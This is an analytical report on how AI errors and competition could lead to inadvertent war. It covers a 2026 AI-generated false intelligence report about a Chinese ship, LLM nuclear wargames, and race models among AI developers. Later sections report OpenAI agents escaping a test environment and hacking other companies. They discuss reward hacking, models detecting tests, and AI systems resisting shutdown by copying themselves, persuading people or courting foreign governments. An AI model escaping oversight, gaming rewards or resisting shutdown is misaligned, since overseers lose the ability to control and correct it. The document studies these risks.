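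The accidents and the statistics have somewhat different implications for the thesis about rivalry and malfunctions. Tension clearly contributed to the deaths of the passengers on three airliners, but whether war followed depended on governments that had time and mostly did not want one. The statistics link arms races to war, but through decisions that needed no accident. They also show a far smaller effect than the model of Barrett and colleagues, in which a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as a calm one. The two figures measure different things, because the table of disputes compares years of arming with years without it, while the model compares the worst weeks with all the others. If hostility does multiply the danger of an accident by hundreds, it does so in a few weeks of acute crisis between countries ready to fire. Iran shot down Flight 752 in such a week, but the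 airliner was leaving Iran's own capital, so the United States had no attack to answer. None of the five cases shows what would happen if a stray missile landed in a rival's territory at such a time.

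## AI errors in military decisions

In the spring of 2026, during the US-Iran war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst produced with an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is the best-documented recent case of an AI error that nearly led one nuclear power to use force against another's ship, although almost everything known about it comes from anonymous officials.

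### The Chinese ship

The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the military circulated it. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake. They cancelled the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

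The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error. But CNN's article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits other officials and shows how many sources supported each claim.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
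| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system | CNN could not find out |

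No official has publicly confirmed the account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators with senior roles in overseeing defence and intelligence have asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. Their letter cites public reports and calls the error a "potential" AI hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Four sources agree on the main events, so the story is probably true in outline.

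The claim about a war is much weaker. A boarding would have led to war only if China had responded with force and the United States had then escalated. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicts a significant diplomatic incident, which seems more likely. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had used outdated maps to find a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombs killed three Chinese citizens, and China rejected the American explanation, but the two countries did not fight. China is much stronger now, and American forces were already at war nearby in 2026, so the earlier restraint is only partly reassuring.

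### The fault, the war and the review

People made the same kind of mistake before chatbots existed. In July 1993 American officials said the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks until Saudi officials, with American experts present, searched it in port and found none. The United States refused to apologise. American intelligence was wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo in both cases, but the government responded by demanding an inspection in 1993 and by launching aircraft in 2026.

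The war probably accounts for much of that difference. It had brought American aircraft and boarding teams to the region and given commanders a reason to look for weapons bound for Iran. It may also have made the report easier to believe. In April, *US Intelligence Indicates China Is Preparing Weapons Shipment to Iran* (Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen, 2026) reported that American officials expected China to send Iran shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, perhaps through a third country. China denied it. Nobody has publicly connected that intelligence to the ship, and CNN did not say where the ship was going, but officials who already expected secret Chinese shipments would have needed less evidence to believe in one.

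Officials had much more time to check the report than a president would have to check a warning of submarine-launched missiles. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day, so American forces could have followed it while analysts reviewed the evidence. Waiting would have done little harm unless the ship was about to unload. Even so, the officials who reviewed the report found the error only when the boarding was close.

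It is unclear whether the review was a routine safeguard or a lucky decision. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for verifying AI-generated information. No public information about the ship suggests a built-in check like the satellite and radar data that exposed the false alarm of November 1979.

The senators also asked about a strike on Minab, in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes what appears to be the same attack, which hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to that account, investigators attributed the strike to an overlooked analyst's note and computer systems that did not share information. If they are right, AI's role is uncertain, and a better AI system might have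 found the note.

### What AI changes between warning and response

Defence officials want AI mainly because it is fast. The Jerusalem Post reports that they argue the United States must not fall behind an adversary such as China. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI and give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. Rivalry may therefore have contributed to the fault by encouraging the military to adopt chatbots before it had agreed how to check their work. CNN did not report whether this analyst was acting on the strategy.

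Faster analysis can produce more false warnings even if each report is as reliable as before. Suppose one report in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. An office that writes 100 reports a week will make such an error about once every ten weeks. If AI lets it write 10,000 a week, it will make about ten such errors every week, and its reviewers will have far more to read.

Those errors are harder to catch when people trust AI too much. The ship report looked like any other intelligence report, so its readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

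Suppose an analyst working without AI makes a serious error in 4 per cent of reports and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of those errors, so 0.4 per cent of reports go out with an error. A chatbot halves the error rate to 2 per cent, but the reviewer now trusts the reports and catches only half the errors. The share of reports that go out with an error rises to 1 per cent, even though fewer had errors before review.

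Training and experience affect how much people trust a machine. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a person. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to. This lends some support to training, but the volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a trained American crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard after their Patriot air-defence system classified it as an incoming missile.

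AI can also increase or reduce the time people have to check a warning. Under Barrett and colleagues' formula, officers leave 0.7 per cent of alarms unresolved if they have ten minutes to decide and need two minutes on average to check an alarm. An AI system that halves the checking time reduces that share to about 0.005 per cent. But if commanders use the time saved to act within four minutes, the share rises to 1.8 per cent, higher than without the system. A rival's faster weapons or planning could also force them to act sooner.

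### Machines reacting to machines

The risk that automated systems will set each other off is hard to study in war, because few armed forces have used such systems against each other. Traders in financial markets have, and regulators have records of nearly every move the systems made.

On 6 May 2010, with markets already nervous about the European debt crisis, an American investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The two US market regulators describe what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then sold them rapidly to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period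 the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

The exchange's safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Prices of individual shares kept swinging wildly for some minutes, and a few shares traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

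This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The firm's program followed its instructions, which were dangerous in a market full of other fast programs. The firm had once made a sale of similar size using a method that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours instead of about 20 minutes. Regulators later found that a London trader had also contributed by placing large orders he intended to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much each of these factors mattered.

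Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. They later replaced this pause with price bands and tightened the rules for stopping the whole market. Those rules stopped trading four times in March 2020. Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

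Some military writers infer from the 2010 stock market "flash crash" that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". The comparison shows how sensible rules can interact badly, but it is a poor guide to stopping a war. An exchange can halt all its traders at once. No one has that authority over two hostile armies, and a commander who pauses alone may lose forces to one who does not. An exchange can also cancel trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Falling prices attract buyers, whereas damage in a war tends to provoke retaliation. However, ships and troops move far more slowly than orders to buy shares, so people often have hours to step in.

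Wargames provide a little direct evidence. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND described a game in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended, though one game cannot show how often this would happen.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in simulated conflicts. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published the most detailed of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In each game, two models led rival fictional states with nuclear weapons. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose their actual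 one, which could be different. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In 20 of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for military targets rather than for destroying cities. No model surrendered or chose to make a lasting concession, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply when it knew the end was near, and it won three-quarters of them. This only partly resembles the danger of short decision times, because a known last turn also removes any reason to worry about what the opponent will do afterwards.

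In 18 of the 21 games in Payne's simulation, at least one action was more severe than the one the model had chosen. Payne built in these accidents to represent the confusion of war, though news reports made them sound like a failing of the models. A random process sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and the opponent saw only the result. The share of games with an accident, 86 per cent, is a consequence of the settings, because games lasted about 16 turns on average and an accident rate of about 12 per cent a turn would be enough to produce it.

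Three of the simulated games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two an accident raised an already extreme nuclear attack by GPT-5.2 to that level. Most accidents did not lead to all-out war. They did so only when a model had already escalated almost that far, as the argument about rivalry and readiness would predict. But a simulation with a ladder of actions and random upward steps will tend to produce this pattern whoever is playing, so the result illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

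An earlier study by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It put one model at a time in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases some launched nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

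Unlike those two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with people playing the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the 214 national security experts made similar choices in many respects, but the models could be more aggressive and changed their behaviour more when the researchers altered the scenario.

Such games cannot give the probability of a nuclear war. No government has announced a plan to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The results depend on the wording of the instructions, the list of actions and the definition of winning. A model that treats the exercise as a game may also behave differently when lives are at stake, and twenty-one games among three models is a small sample. The models' sensitivity to deadlines is still a useful warning for anyone considering one as an adviser,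 because a model that gives cautious advice in ordinary tests may not in a crisis.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

The case for using AI in nuclear warning is strongest where people are slow or overloaded. A program that compared NORAD's displays with the raw sensor data would have found the contradictions in November 1979 and June 1980 almost at once. A program could also check a rising rocket against notices of scientific launches, including any that had reached the wrong office, as Norway's may have in 1995. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI would help leaders make better decisions but must never make those decisions for them.

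Sceptics reply that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the system on simulations. Such a system might have confidently classified the false attack of November 1979 as real, because that attack was itself a simulation. An enemy could also try to deceive the system. As with better sensors, leaders who trusted it more might act on a warning they would once have doubted.

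An AI program that can only flag attack warnings as doubtful will not create new false alarms, though its errors may lead officers to dismiss a real attack. A country whose submarines would survive that mistake can accept the risk more easily than a country that relies on silos. A program that can also raise warnings adds another source of false ones. Using AI only to flag doubtful warnings seems worth developing, provided that officers can see which data the program relied on.

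A few writers want an automated system for responding to an attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States should develop one because new missiles leave so little time to decide. It would ensure retaliation even if the president were dead, but it would also remove the last person who might recognise a false alarm. Submarines and survivable command posts offer much of the same assurance while leaving the decision to a person.

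Governments could also be tempted to automate nuclear threats to make them more believable. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that automation has this effect because a leader can no longer back down once a machine is set to carry out the threat. They tested this with British members of parliament and samples of the public, using an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Automated threats could make people take the danger more seriously and become more willing to give way. Schwartz and Horowitz regard this as a warning, since the same commitment would raise the risk of a war that nobody wanted. Survey answers are only a rough guide to what a cabinet would do, and a real government would first have to convince its opponent that the machine existed and was switched on.

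Human judgement has serious weaknesses too. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin describe several in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020). People under stress rely on quick, emotional thinking. Their concern for victims does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk, and they may give national security so much weight that other values hardly count. A president who has six minutes to decide and a confident recommendation from a machine may therefore do little more than approve it.

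### Promises to keep humans in control

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises rule out the fully automatic system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Countries give up little by keeping them, and they make it harder for an official to argue that a rival's automation leaves no choice but to automate too.

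Promises to keep humans in control have a weakness, which the Chinese ship episode illustrates. Humans were in control throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, commanders ordered the preparations, and armed people were about to carry out the boarding. They were all acting on a false claim from a chatbot. The American promise also covers actions that inform the president's decision, but a person who cannot trace a claim to its source satisfies the wording and provides little protection.

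Rivals cannot easily verify these commitments either. An inspector can confirm that a human is at a console but not whether that person ever disagrees with the software. Some commitments are also easy to withdraw. The three senators criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive whose accompanying rules barred agencies from removing humans from critical nuclear decisions. In December 2024, Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence law, which a president cannot revoke alone.

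The senators want standards strict enough that no intelligence report in circulation contains an AI-generated error. No organisation could meet that standard, since human analysts have never met it for their own errors. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, makes a more practical proposal. He wants analysts to keep checking claims against several sources. This works only if at least one source reaches the reviewer without passing through the same model, just as a second type of sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. The military could apply this rule to any report that might lead to the use of force. Checking a report about a slow-moving cargo ship this way would have taken a few hours.

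## Competition between AI developers and the safety of their systems

A few companies build the leading AI models that armed forces and other customers use, and each wants to release the best one first. A company that spends another month on testing gives its rivals a month to catch up or pull ahead. Several researchers have modelled this problem mathematically. Since 2025, developers' safety policies and public statements have also provided some evidence of how much competition affects developers.

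### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's level of safety. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

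A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if its *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its *e* is 1. The name is slightly misleading, because a company may feel no hostility toward its competitor and still have a high *e* if the loser would be shut out of the whole market.

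Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

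In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can keep its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, its safety is 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, its safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent although neither team's skill has changed. The leader lowers its safety to deter the second team from cutting corners, so the risk rises even if the second team never does so.

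The size of the lead depends on chance and on the number of teams. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
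| Nobody's capability, including their own | 1 | 50% | 80% |

Ignorance is safer in this model because no team can find out that a rival is close behind. However, the model leaves out time, so each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot wait for safety research to progress.

### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two countries that can wait and learn about a technology before deploying it. At each stage, a country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off.

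Safety research can backfire in this model because countries may respond to it by taking more risks. For example, a country might choose to deploy a weak system with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster rather than a powerful one with a 30 per cent chance. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 15 per cent, the country may switch, which would triple the risk it takes. If research cuts it to 3 per cent, switching would make everyone safer. In a more hostile race, the country might already have deployed the powerful system at 30 per cent, so even a cut to 15 per cent would halve the risk. Partial progress on safety is therefore most useful when rivals are already being reckless.

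A close race can be safer or more dangerous than a lopsided one. If hostility is moderate, or the country that is behind has little chance of winning, that country doesn't deploy a risky system, and the danger grows if it catches up. If hostility is high and the country is only slightly behind, it may deploy a system it barely understands. Catching up would then reduce the danger, because it could compete with a system it understood better. Greater hostility never lowers the risk.

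Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that developers take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's choices in earlier rounds. A laboratory game cannot show how a company's board would behave, but it suggests that people can follow this pattern without an unusual appetite for risk.

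### How much of the haste comes from rivals

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled three developers during the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. In the model, when the developers race, they get through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

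Developers in this model go too fast because they are competing for a prize and because each one ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Removing the competition first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk, but removing it after developers already take that danger into account closes much less. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, as the conditions for an inadvertent war do. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent.

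Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that developers would put half their computing power into research. Gan therefore assumes that developers are racing and works out the consequences. In the model, restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

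Danger can also make rivals more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back, without any government telling them to, if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. This is only partly reassuring, because real firms would have to judge the danger correctly, and their lost profits would be small compared with the harm to everyone else.

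Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that breaks ranks can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues had found secrecy safer because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns about its rival learns only how close the race is, whereas firms that can react to each other need to see whether the other is still holding back. Real developers release new AI models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's account seems closer to their situation.

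Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as many people call it, depends on how much the winner gains. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so *W* measures the winner's advantage. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, and racing against a rival that has paused raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent.

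| Winner's advantage (*W*) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.26 | Better to pause | Better to pause |
| Between about 0.26 and 0.53 | Better to pause | Better to race |
| Above about 0.53 | Better to race | Better to race |

Only the last row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, each country would rather pause if it trusts the other to pause too, so inspections could be enough to stop the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the advantage of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing think, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

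### Uber's emergency brakes

Engineers had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking before the fatal Uber crash of March 2018. Uber had also programmed its own system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software kept reclassifying the victim, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, and failed to predict her path. In simulations of 20 versions of the crash, Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17.

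Uber was well behind in the race to build self-driving cars. The New York Times reported a few days later that its cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a human driver taking over, while its rival Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. Companies counted these interventions differently, but the gap was enormous. Switching off emergency braking made the car seem more capable but also made it less safe, which is the trade-off assumed in the models.

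Competition only partly explains Uber's fatal crash. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The Safety Board also criticised the company's safety culture. Waymo competed in the same market and had no fatal crash in testing, so pressure from rivals did not force every company to make Uber's choices.

### Safety promises with conditions

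Leading AI developers publish policies on the safeguards they will have in place before they build or release a dangerous model. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In a 2026 document about new legal requirements, OpenAI wrote that the same framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

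Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, gives the company's reasoning that blindly following the old principle would not make the world safer while competitors pressed on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which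 took effect in July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic's decision is better evidence of competitive pressure than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic gave up a commitment and named competition as a reason. OpenAI's clause shows only that it wanted the option. The reasoning behind both is defensible, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But if every developer's promises depend on the others', the least careful developer has a large influence on how safe the rest will be.

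The evidence on testing time is more limited. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, had reported that some testers were given days when they had once had months, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release new models quickly. The company was also automating more of its tests, so the amount of testing may not have fallen in proportion to review time. Nobody has published a comparison showing how many faults the shorter reviews missed.

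By 2026 developers were saying openly that they could not slow down alone. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The statement referred to "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

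Companies have an obvious motive to blame rivals for their own speed, but these signatories were asking for limits that would bind their own employers, which makes the complaint more credible. The companies' behaviour suggests that the pressure is strong but has limits. In July, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, OpenAI paused training without waiting for anyone else. It paused again in September after a second escape. A developer can evidently stop for a while when its own systems have caused a concrete danger. A long pause over a danger that has not yet appeared would cost far more and be harder to justify to investors.

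### Reasons to doubt the race

A company can lose a great deal by releasing something unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers may find out that a developer ignored safety, in which case it earns nothing. Suppose that ignoring safety makes a developer twice as fast as a careful rival and so raises its market share from a half to two-thirds. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, the developer can then expect to earn less by ignoring safety than by being careful once the chance of exposure passes 25 per cent.

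Self-driving car developers have faced commercial and regulatory consequences after accidents. Uber suspended its tests after a crash and sold the business in 2020. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The threat of such consequences works as a discipline when accidents are visible and small enough for the market to survive, but it offers much less protection against a first accident that is catastrophic.

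Safety work can also make products better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it later helped turn erratic language models into assistants that people would pay for. In such cases, the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model disappears. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that a developer may use the benefit to release more powerful systems sooner.

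American companies and officials often give China as the reason not to slow down AI development. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it far from clear that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

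Public behaviour is imperfect evidence of what a government is doing in secret, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that China may start to race if it comes to believe the story. American developers would also still face competition from each other. But if China isn't racing, the argument that an American slowdown would give it the lead is much weaker, and an agreement among a few companies in one country could do more good.

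Some writers accept that there is a race and argue that the United States should try to win it by a wide margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the country room to slow down later and "get safety right". The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this. At enmity of 0.4, doubling a lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1. But if the effort to pull ahead also raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4, below the original 0.5. The leader would also have to choose to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

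### The antitrust obstacle

If restraint by one developer achieves little, the obvious remedy is for several to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid them to agree on this privately. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a deal to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers by giving them less for their money.

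The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they argue that competition encourages each company to take responsibility. The models suggest that competition does this poorly when an accident at one company would harm everyone. The plaintiffs' argument about private agreements between dominant firms is stronger, because such agreements can protect profits as well as the public. Their evidence of an actual agreement, at least as Huamani describes it, consists largely of public statements, and agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal.

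The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. An article in Lawfare had already argued that uncertainty about antitrust law deters developers from working together on safety, whether or not the legal danger is real. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

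Government regulation would avoid the problem, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for it. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September. On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a speed limit could matter. It assumes that developers spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research, and it puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent. Requiring every developer to spend 25 per cent would reduce that chance to about 54 per cent, whereas the common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

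## AI accidents that need no rival, and accidents mistaken for attacks

A false missile warning is harmless if everyone ignores it, because there are no missiles. An AI system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend could do damage itself, and ignoring the first signs would give it more time. This is the main weakness in the comparison with nuclear false alarms, and it raises a serious objection to the view that rivalry matters more than malfunctions.

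### When the malfunction does the harm

Hostility affects the nuclear chain mostly through people, because it makes leaders readier to believe a warning and to order a launch. An AI system that causes harm directly bypasses both steps. In simplified form:

rate of catastrophe = dangerous systems built per year × chance that one escapes its developers' control × chance that nobody stops it in time

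None of these factors requires a second country. Rendall and colleagues describe how the first might arise. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a system does in training but not why, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. So a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, especially as leading models can often tell when they are being tested. More resources and protection from being switched off would help with almost any goal, so the system could do great harm without being hostile to people.

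Experts disagree about how likely power-seeking AI is to emerge. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that it would do so by 2043.

People who emphasise rivalry reply that it affects all three factors. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race would leave less time for research on controlling AI and draw money and staff away from it. It would also increase secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

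The risk of an accident also rises with the number of developers, even if they are all on good terms. In what Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse", the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

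Rivalry could also make a dangerous system harder to switch off. A sufficiently capable system might prevent a shutdown by copying itself or persuading people to leave it running, and better relations between countries would do little to stop it. But people might keep a less capable system running because they depended on it. For example, a government whose air defences relied on a faulty AI system would hesitate to turn it off during a crisis. Rivalry might also lead governments to protect an escaped system. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

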